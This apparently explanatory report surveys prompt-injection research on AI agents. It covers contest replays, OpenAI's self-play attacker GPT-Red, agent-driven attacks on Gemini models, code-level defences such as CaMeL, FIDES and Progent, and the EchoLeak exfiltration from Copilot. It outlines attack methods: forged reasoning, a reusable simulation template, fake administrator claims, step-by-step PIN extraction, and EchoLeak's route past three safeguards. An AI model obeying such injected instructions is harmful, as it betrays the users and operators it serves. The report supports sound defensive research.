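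General ability did not predict robustness well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score on a difficult science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Across all the models, the correlation between that score and the attack success rate was weak enough to be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on how a company trains its models than on their general ability.

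### Attacks that work on strong models also work on weak ones

After the contest, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry.

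Testing a strong model on recorded attacks therefore reveals little about it if most of those attacks were recorded against weaker models, as they were here. The strong model will resist nearly all of them, but it would probably have done so without any special training. Replays are also unreliable because a model's replies vary from one run to the next, so an attack often failed when the researchers ran it again on the same model it had broken.

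Some attacks worked on other scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One participant wrote a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Sixty-three successful attacks used it with small changes, covering 21 of the 41 scenarios (including four from a warm-up round) and nine models. A safeguard that handles each of those 21 scenarios separately would miss the template the attacks share.

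Forged reasoning, the attack that Ye and colleagues studied, had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, but that rate was only 4.3%, compared with about 3% for all attempts. The next two strategies had almost the same rate. The organisers had turned off reasoning in most of the models, so the contest was not a good test of this attack.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

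Even a large contest yields a limited set of successful attacks, and a model trained on them may learn only those particular patterns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's response, a model that keeps producing new attacks. Eric Wallace also led the earlier work on the instruction hierarchy.

GPT-Red learns through self-play, in which an attacking model trains against several defending models while they train against it. The method extends the one Guo and colleagues used for short rules that a program could check, and now covers web pages, email, code and images.

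Suppose the defender's task is to summarise the gardening club's email in two neutral sentences, and the attacker's goal is to add a limerick. A round of training would go like this:

1. The attacker sees the user's request and the original email. It may change only the email.
2. It writes a draft and runs the defender on it. It then sees some of what the defender did, often including the probabilities of the defender's words, and revises the draft.
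3. It submits a final version. Automatic checks reject anything a real attacker could not have done, such as a change to the user's own message.
4. The defender reads the email and carries on with the task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the limerick appears. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the summary. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models.

A plain order to write a limerick might work at first. Once the defender learns to ignore such orders, the attacker gets no reward for them and has to find something else. In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate rose whenever it found a new trick and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Simple orders to override earlier instructions appeared early in training, and forged reasoning only later.

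An attacker trained this way against a single defender often learned just one trick, which suited its latest opponent. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses, so the attacker had to work out what would succeed against each one. They also tested attackers against defenders from different stages of a training run. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, including old ones, so they had not forgotten what they learned earlier.

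GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest published safety training run.

Some of what such attackers learn is of little use. In one exercise, the system message banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader recorded as a violation. The attacker had found a flaw in the exercise, and a defender trained on this attack might learn to refuse Chinese. Other tricks were more serious. GPT-Red searched for a secret four-digit PIN by narrowing the range of possible numbers at each step. Glukhov and colleagues had described this kind of piecemeal extraction as a theoretical risk.

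### A vending machine in the office

Wallace and colleagues first compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from Gray Swan's contest and GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5, asked for a single attack, did about as well as the human participants. GPT-Red succeeded far more often than either, though it could test its drafts on the target. The researchers do not conclude that it is better than people in general, because people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red has never explored.

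They also tested GPT-Red on a working business, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent. The agent, made by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order something worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. Its message to the real machine included false details indicating that it came from a trusted administrator.

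The trial involved one agent, and the simulation gave GPT-Red more practice than most attackers could get unnoticed. But the trial shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system whose exact design the attacker does not know. It also shows that a lot can depend on a model's judgement about who is speaking, although in this case ordinary software could have checked whether the sender was an administrator.

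### How far the training carried over

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested it in several ways, without the filters that surround the model in its products.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | How it differed from training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacking in contest scenarios | New scenarios, same attacker | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Recorded human attacks from the contest | New scenarios, different attackers | None succeeded |
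| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Stronger attacks or unfamiliar tasks | Success rate for the defender from just over 50% to 89% |
| Forged reasoning in a user's or developer's message | New attacks from GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

GPT-5.6's perfect score against human attacks is weak evidence that it is robust. Contest participants wrote those attacks in late 2025 for older models, most of them less robust than GPT-5.6, and attacks written for weaker models rarely work on stronger ones. The participants had no chance to adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

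GPT-Red could revise its attacks, so the figure below 4% comes from an adaptive test. But GPT-5.6 had also been trained against GPT-Red, so it may have learned to resist that attacker's methods in particular. Only a test with a different attacker of similar strength could settle this.

The held-out tests come closest to measuring whether robustness carries over to attacks and tasks left out of training. For one, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For others, they withheld one dataset from each field, such as web search, and excluded coding agents from training entirely. GPT-5.6 improved on all of these tests during training without being trained on them, but it still failed between 11% and nearly 50% of cases, depending on the test. Some of those failures are errors in the tests, since Wallace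 and colleagues say that mislabelled and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

So training on varied attacks makes a model more robust to attacks it wasn't trained on, more than Edelman and colleagues found when they trained a model against one deceptive cue at a time. But the improvement is incomplete and narrower than the label "most robust model" might suggest. GPT-Red itself had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on jailbreaks.

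### Sixteen agents and a harmless goal

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models with a different attacker and deliberately harmless goals. A model may refuse an injection that asks for a user's passwords because the request looks dangerous, without noticing that it came from someone other than the user. A harmless request removes that clue. In one of their 100 scenarios, the user books a chemistry lesson, and the attacker has to get the agent to record a blood pressure and heart rate in a health app, a harmless action that the user never requested.

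Sixteen agents attacked the target in eight teams of two. Each agent could test 20 injections per scenario, for a total of up to 320. An injection earned 0.4 points for getting the target to call the right tool and up to 0.6 more for the right details, such as the exact heart rate. The agents could see from these partial scores when they were getting closer. They could also post notes for one another and look up the best injections found so far. Each team began with a strategy from a library of methods that had worked on an older Gemini model.

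The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

| Target | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

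The last three are open-weight models that score well on tests of general ability, so the contest's finding about ability and robustness still held a year later.

Weaker attackers almost never broke Argon. In the main comparison, agents running on any of the three Flash models failed in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. In a second set of runs, Argon resisted 97% of the time against Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A company that tested Argon only with the previous generation of attackers would have had good reason to think it immune, but testing it with Argon as the attacker would have shown that it was not.

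Argon dropped poor strategies and settled on good ones faster than the other attackers. It was also better at making the unwanted tool call look like something the user's task required, the same approach that defeated many of the safeguards in Nasr and colleagues' study. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that skill at prompt injection goes with skill at other kinds of hacking, because Argon also scored far higher than the other attackers on a test of exploiting software flaws. The evidence for this comes mostly from Argon, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were about equally good at prompt injection even though they scored 54% and 32% on the same test.

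The attackers gained most from reusing methods that had worked. In one run against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon's agents started with an empty library and added each new successful method as they moved between scenarios. The target resisted all 150 attempts in 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when the library stayed empty. The contest participant with the simulation template similarly reused what had worked, but by hand.

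### How one model can score both below 1% and 34%

According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks from Gray Swan's contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But the agents hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of their scenarios. Both figures can be right because the tests differ in almost everything that affects the result.

The contest figure is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, while the 34% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 320 attempts worked. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works in 100 attempts is 63%. Likewise, a 0.13% chance per attempt is enough to reach 34% in 320 attempts.

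The attacks differ too, since the figures below 1% come from replaying attacks that people wrote for other models, whereas the agents wrote theirs for the model they were attacking. The contest's goals were also harmful, so a model's training to avoid harm could help it resist. Disabled outer defences partly explain why the agents' results look so much worse than what users experience, but they explain less of the gap with the original contest, which also ran without filters.

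Attack success varied widely with the test conditions, even for the same pair of models. With GLM-5.3 attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash, the agents succeeded in about 89% of the harmless scenarios within 150 attempts. When the same two models were tested on AgentDojo, whose goals are mostly malicious, with Google's outer defences switched on, a version of the attack succeeded in six of 80 scenarios (7.5%) within 25 attempts. Too many conditions changed at once to say which made the most difference.

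Kurakin and colleagues argue that the 34% matters, even though little harm comes from an agent writing down a heart rate, because an attacker could build something harmful from steps that each look routine. The result is also relevant to the limerick in the gardening club's email, which no amount of training against dangerous requests would stop.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

Published figures for two Claude models show how far real attempts are from being independent of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a new model. These figures are for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, without added safeguards.

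| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |

The calculation in the last column works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100 or more, because it assumes that every situation is equally easy to attack. If half of all situations were impossible to break and each attempt in the other half had a 2% chance of success, the average chance would still be 1%. But after 100 attempts the attacker would have succeeded in only 43% of situations, not 63%, and could never get past 50%.

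Attackers who learn from their failures raise the figure again. In the agents' attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash, resistance fell from 34% after 150 attempts to 10% after 320, as expected if later attempts worked as often as earlier ones. Argon's resistance fell from 87% to 66%, when a constant rate would have left it at 74%. The agents must have broken the easiest scenarios first, so they were probably getting better at the harder ones. With only 100 scenarios, part of the gap between 66% and 74% could be chance.

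Whether repeated attacks matter also depends on what the agent is doing. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without any added safeguards. For the agent that used a screen, adding safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A company would still be unwise to let such an agent handle payments.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark for these attacks. The company has since released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

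Neither this result nor OpenAI's figure of under 4% for GPT-5.6 is directly comparable with the 34% for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI and Google used different attackers, and each chose its own goals and number of attempts. Nobody has yet published a test in which GPT-Red and Google's agents attack the same new models under the same conditions. Until somebody does, buyers can properly compare models only within a single test, and they should ask how many attempts the attacker had and whether it was as capable as the model it was attacking.

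## Tests of rules enforced by code outside the model

A developer can instruct a mail assistant never to write to strangers, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. The developer can also put a small program between the assistant and the mail server that refuses any message to an address outside the user's contacts. This program works even if an email has fooled the model, because it only checks the recipient's address against the contact list. The proofs about filters and shared embeddings do not cover this arrangement, since ordinary software makes the final decision about each action.

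*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of enforcing rules outside the model to the reference monitor, which J. P. Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt to use a system's resources. It has to be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify. In an agent, it sits between the model and the tools. The hard part is deciding which actions to allow, since that depends on what the user wants.

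### A plan the email cannot change

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two language models, one that can use tools but never sees untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) builds on this division in a system called CaMeL. According to the summary in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model with tools writes a fixed program from the user's request alone, and software checks each tool call against policies about where the data in the call came from.

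Suppose the user asks a mail assistant to find out where the gardening club is meeting on Thursday and to email the place to Priya. The planning model sees only this request and writes a program with four steps:

1. Fetch the club's latest email.
2. Have the reading model find the meeting place in it.
3. Look up Priya's address in the user's contacts.
4. Send the meeting place to that address.

The email gives the library as the meeting place. It also contains an instruction for any AI assistant to write to the club's secretary as well. The reading model processes this line in step 2 and may treat it as a genuine instruction, but it has no tool for sending mail, and the program has no step for writing to the secretary. The reading model can only return text, which the program puts in the message to Priya.

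While the program runs, the software records where each value came from and who may read it. Before step 4, it checks this record and allows the message because the address came from the user's contacts. If the user had asked the assistant to write to whoever is collecting names for the meeting, the address would have come from the email, and the software could have blocked the message or asked the user to approve it.

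The reading model might still return "the library" followed by a limerick about marmalade, and Priya would receive both. CaMeL's threat model, the set of attacks it is meant to stop, explicitly excludes attacks that only change text. No injection within that threat model succeeded on AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the benchmark's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for the same agent without a safeguard. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens.

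### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before anyone has opened the email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model plan one step at a time and tracks what has influenced it. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One shows whether the data is trusted, and anything that draws on untrusted data becomes untrusted too. The other lists who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

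The software then enforces two main policies. An action with consequences can go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence the choice of action. Information can go only to people allowed to read it.

Under these policies, an assistant that had opened a single email could do very little afterwards. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, a named container that the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. If the user asks the assistant to send a colleague a summary of three emails, a separate model without tools writes the summary, and the planning model passes it on without reading it.

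Other tasks require the planning model to learn something from the text. For example, a user might want a calendar entry if any of the last three emails contains a meeting request. Costa and colleagues propose limiting the reading model's answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the date and time into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool. A deceptive email could cause a false yes and a bogus appointment, but a yes-or-no answer cannot give the planning model an instruction to forward the user's mail.

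In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, but the researchers ruled these out after inspecting them, which left none. In some of the cases they ruled out across their tests, the policy had allowed the attacker's action, such as a Slack message without a link. FIDES enforced its policies, but those policies do not forbid everything an attacker might want. The result is also partly due to the researchers labelling as untrusted every field in which the benchmark places an injection. A company would have to work out for itself where attacks might come from.

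The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered much of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies hardly restricted the ordinary agent and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a better reasoner. A better model cannot recover every loss, though, because in more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks the right action depends on the content of the data. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed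 to prevent.

### Passing on numbers and choices instead of text

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built whole agents around restricted answers, which the FIDES tests had left out. Their reading model can pass only four kinds of value to the acting model: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can hold a sentence. The developer also limits how many values the reading model may return, because a long row of numbers could spell out a message.

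The researchers built three agents that must act on information from untrusted text. A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. A scheduling agent receives a list of time slots taken from the other person's emails. A bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug and the numbers of the files and lines where it probably is, but not the user's description of the problem.

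| Agent | Tasks completed, no safeguard | Tasks completed, restricted answers | Attack success rate, no safeguard | Attack success rate, restricted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Fixing software | 68.3% | 45% | 98.9% | 0% |

The rates for scheduling and fixing software are shares of all attacked tasks, while the shopping rate covers only products that the agent usually chose when nobody attacked it. The design gives a better reason for confidence than the test results, because the attacker's words never reach the model that acts. The results alone would normally be weak evidence, since each agent faced only one fixed attack text. How many successes an agent loses under this design depends on how much of the information it needs can be reduced to a few numbers. A scheduling agent needs little more than a time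 slot, but a software fault often takes a paragraph to explain, and the software agent lost about a third of its successes.

Restricted answers can still be false. A review might trick the reading model into giving a good product a score of 0. The shopping agent limits the damage by using the median score. If five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8, and it stays at 8 if one of the 9s becomes a 0. With only one review, the false score would be the median. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem that their method does not solve.

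### Rules for each tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call the agent makes, including calls that only fetch something to read, but it does not hide untrusted text from the model that acts. Its policies are lists of rules, each of which names a tool and limits the details of the call. In the gardening club example, the rules might allow the assistant to read mail from the club, look up contacts and send mail to Priya. The software blocks any call that no rule allows, so a message to the secretary would not go out.

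Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so before a language model has seen any untrusted text, it writes them from the user's request. It can propose changes as the agent finds more information. Once the agent has found Priya's address, the model can replace a rule that allows mail to several addresses with one that allows only hers. But an injection in an email might cause it to add the secretary's address.

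A second program therefore compares the old and new policies. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool call that the old one did not. The program is a solver, which uses logic to check every possible call instead of testing examples. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of proposed changes needed it.

Static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time on average without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests the researchers approved every expansion of the policy automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the approval step did not contribute to the low rates. With the first policy left unchanged, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate was zero,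 although someone checking rules for an experiment is probably more attentive than a user at work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a separate test of Progent with handwritten rules, in which no attack succeeded on the available parts of AgentDojo.

### Attackers who adapt to the rules

Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have mostly tested safeguards of this kind with static attacks, as they had the prompts, training methods and filters that Nasr and colleagues later broke. In June 2026 Narisetty's team tried an adaptive attack on Progent. It tried to convince the model that writes the rules that the attacker's action was a necessary step and already approved. The agent and the rule-writing model both ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model.

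Without Progent, static attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases. With Progent, they succeeded in 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%. The adaptive attack may have done worse because disguising the command made it less forceful, so the agent was less likely to obey. The attack used a single handwritten template that did not improve after each failure, and it covered only eight user tasks in each of three areas. The agent also ignored every injection in its office tasks, even without a safeguard. In their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o, Progent's designers had found success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. These results are encouraging, but neither team used an attacker as strong as those in Nasr and colleagues' study.

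Ma and colleagues ran a broader comparison with AutoDojo, a program that adapts injections to the agent it attacks. A language model uses the results of earlier versions to guess what kind of safeguard might be present and to write a new version. It gets six rounds for each combination of attacker's goal and injection location. Its only feedback is the number of user tasks each version hijacked, and its input doesn't identify the safeguard. The researchers tested ten safeguards on five models, using 389 combinations of user task and attack from AgentDojo.

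The table gives results for Progent and CaMeL. The figures for tasks completed are for agents that were not under attack. The attack success rates are the share of the 389 combinations in which AutoDojo's attacks succeeded.

| Model | Tasks completed: no safeguard | Progent | CaMeL | Attack success: no safeguard | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 63% | 26% | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0% |
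| GPT-5.4-mini | 77% | 74% | 53% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 58% | 28% | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 79% | 39% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 63% | 40% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

On GPT-4o-mini, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against the text filter PIGuard from zero to 28%. It made no real difference against Progent (8.2% for static attacks and 7.7% for adaptive ones), and the rate against CaMeL stayed at zero. All of CaMeL's failures were in travel tasks, where static attacks succeeded about as often as adaptive ones. Some of these failures may have been attacks that only changed the wording of an answer. Costa and colleagues found such attacks among the successes recorded by AgentDojo.

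AutoDojo's attacker had far fewer attempts than the search attack in Nasr and colleagues' study, and did not know the safeguard's design. An attacker who knew the policies could look for ways to cause harm using only the allowed actions. Rewording an attack cannot get a blocked call past the software, but attackers have not yet tried hard to misuse the calls it allows.

### How much usefulness the protection costs

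CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by seven percentage points with o3, but by 25 to 51 points in AutoDojo's tests. The models were different, and a weak model has difficulty writing a correct program without seeing the data. The tasks also differed, because AutoDojo's tests left out AgentDojo's office tasks. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of those tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on the data it reads, so they are relatively easy for a design that fixes its plan in advance.

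These safeguards perform much worse on more open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, Ma and colleagues found that Progent cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 47% to 7% on GPT-4o-mini, and from 37% to 2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks still succeeded in 13% and 4% of cases, respectively. The paper that introduced AgentDyn reported that agents with CaMeL completed none of the tasks and that no attack succeeded. Because an agent that does nothing is also safe from attack, attack success rates are of little use for judging a safeguard unless the share of tasks completed is reported too.

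Even a simple, sensible rule can block legitimate work. *Learning to Inject* criticises fixed plans for giving up the flexibility that makes agents useful. In a small test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of approved payees lowered the share of banking tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a genuine first payment to someone new. The list brought no measurable benefit in that test, since both models already resisted every attack without a safeguard. It did block seven calls that the attacker had prompted, and it might help more with a weaker model or a stronger attacker.

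### Looking for a known secret

Code can also check what a model writes to its user. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three made-up credentials in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had an attacking program try to extract them (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*). The attacker, which also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, sent ten messages in each round and built on the five that had worked best. The study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks.

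The table shows how long the main safeguards lasted in campaigns of up to 500 rounds. A serious leak is one that scored at least 0.9 out of 1, with each credential counting for 0.3.

| Safeguard | Round of the first serious leak |
|---|---|
| Filter on the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Marks around the user's messages | 84 |
| Ranking of instructions in the prompt | 247 |
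| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Check on the model's replies | None |
| All of these together | None |

The check on replies was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. With this check in place, either alone or with the other safeguards, 15,000 attacks produced no recorded leaks. (The paper also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.) A known secret is unusually easy to protect because the developer has the exact text, so the code can compare strings without interpreting the reply or guessing how an attacker might ask. Developers have no comparable list of every sentence that could hijack an agent.

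The perfect score partly reflects how the researchers measured leaks. Both the scoring and the check looked for exact text. If the secret were "rhubarb" and the model wrote it backwards, the check would let the reply through and the scoring would not count it as a leak. The attacker also learned from those scores, so it had no reason to try for reversed or encoded answers. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, acknowledge that reworded and encoded secrets can get past both the check and the scoring.

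They also tested all the other safeguards together, without the check on replies. In 5,000 attacks there were 23 leaks, none with a score above 0.1, so no credential appeared in full. The other safeguards did not collapse without the check in this test, although a longer campaign might have done more damage. Their best advice is to keep secrets out of prompts. If a separate program holds the password and uses it when necessary, the model has no password to reveal, even in code.

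### When the next step has to come from the email

Rules written in advance work poorly for tasks that depend on context. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever the gardening club's email requests, any rules that specify the right actions will have to draw on the email, which is untrusted text. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that agents on long tasks will have to deal repeatedly with other people and outside sources.

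Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. When PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% of cases where the user specified everything, 31% where the user named the action but left details to outside text, and 54% where the user left the action open. Progent showed no such pattern, and its rate was at most 11% in every group. One reason is that the rules it derives from an open request often allow only reading, which prevents the attacker from making the agent act but can also keep the agent from doing the tasks the user wanted done. Only 24 of the 389 cases left the action open, so the figures for that group are rough.

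FIDES's yes-or-no questions and fixed lists are a compromise. For example, a developer could let the content of an email determine whether the system adds an appointment, sends a standard reply or does nothing. This works if the developer can foresee the useful choices and a wrong choice does little harm.

### False details in an allowed action

An email can also mislead an agent without changing which action it takes. Suppose the gardening club sends an invoice for seedlings and the user asks the assistant to pay it. The assistant has to get the account number from the invoice, so a rule that allows this will also let a forged invoice through, and a rule that forbids it will block the genuine one. Ma and colleagues describe a case in which an injection written as ordinary billing details passed PIGuard unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker's account.

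The software needs a second source to tell the two invoices apart, such as a record of the account that the club has used before. Sometimes no second source exists. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) calls this kind of attack value injection and gives the example of a web page that recommends a malicious copy of a software package, with fake replies to support it. Restricting the answer to a short form does not prevent the attack, because a false name can fit that form too. The paper also points out that some facts, such as which code repository provides a certain function, can be checked only against the repository itself. An agent that refused to trust the repository could not do the job.

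### Policies, labels and approvals

Code enforces a policy reliably even when the policy is flawed. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a program that checks an agent's tool calls. The test replayed the calls that AgentDojo's attacks would need, and the program blocked 523 of 588 attackers' goals (88.9%) and allowed the other 65. It also allowed every necessary call in 91 of the 97 user tasks. Because the program always gives the same answer to the same call, an attack that gets through once would get through every time. In an agent that runs all day, a single overlooked permission may matter more than a low average rate of successful attacks suggests.

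Labels can also be wrong. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, CaMeL will treat it as the user's own. Text can also be mislabeled when it passes between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a test in which a user wanted feedback sent to two people about their websites, one of which contained an injection. Each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, but text from the website became part of the instructions that another agent received as trusted. Every successful attack in that test worked this way. No attacks succeeded against a version that kept the labels when data moved between agents.

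When the rules cannot settle a case, these systems can ask the user. An attacker can try to influence the answer, for instance with an address that looks like the club's. Users also get tired of answering. If an agent proposed 500 policy changes in a day and 6% needed approval, its user would see 30 requests and might soon approve them without reading. Attacks on Progent rarely succeeded when approval was automatic, which suggests that careless approval is not always disastrous, but few of the attacks tested were designed to exploit it.

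An agent can leak information without making a forbidden call. If it opens one web page when the answer in a private message is yes and another when the answer is no, whoever runs the pages learns the answer from which one it visits. CaMeL's designers demonstrated similar leaks against their own system. FIDES prevents secrets from being copied to the wrong person, but it does not stop an observer from inferring information from the order of the agent's actions. Preventing all such leaks would require forbidding many ordinary actions after the agent has read anything private.

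### Jailbreaks need no forbidden action

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all assume that the user's request is legitimate and protect it from interference by others. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and the harm is usually the reply itself. If a cookery assistant must not give out marmalade recipes, removing its tools will not stop it from writing one. Checking where the request came from will not help either, because it came from the user, whom these systems trust.

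Code could compare the reply with a list of forbidden recipes, but a recipe, unlike a password, has no fixed wording. Someone or something has to judge what the reply means, which is the job of safety training and filters like Anthropic's. Ordinary code can replace that judgment only where the developer is willing to fix the answers in advance. An assistant that can only choose among 20 prepared replies about opening hours and bookings will never give out the recipe, but it also cannot answer any question those replies do not cover.

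## Attacks observed on deployed systems

Benchmarks and contests test agents that researchers set up for the purpose, while field evidence comes from finished products and text that strangers have published. Field evidence can therefore show what attackers bother to do and which weaknesses remain in a product with all its safeguards on. It cannot provide an attack success rate, because nobody counts the malicious emails that an assistant ignored, attackers do not publish their failures, and there is no comparable group of companies without a safeguard.

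Many of the best-known cases are also demonstrations, in which researchers hijack a product and tell its maker. These prove that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it. When a scam page is found, somebody has tried a real attack, but it may be unknown whether any agent followed the page's instructions. Most of the companies that publish such findings also sell protection against these attacks.

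### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. They reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. It became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, or EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account.

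The email stays in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieves it along with internal files, which puts the attacker's text and the confidential documents in the same input. Copilot cannot send email by itself, so the attacker uses the email to make it include an image in its answer and put the most sensitive details in the image's web address. The employee's software tries to load the image as soon as the answer appears, and the request carries the details to the attacker. For example, if the attacker wanted to know where a meeting was being held, their server might receive a request for an image called "library".

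Microsoft had safeguards at three points along this route.

| Safeguard | What it relied on | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for injected instructions | Injections looking like orders to an assistant | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Filter that removed outside links from answers | Links having the usual format | Copilot wrote the link in a less common format |
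| Browser rule that loaded images only from approved addresses | Approved addresses not passing requests on | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list fetched the attacker's address |

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen a broken image at most.

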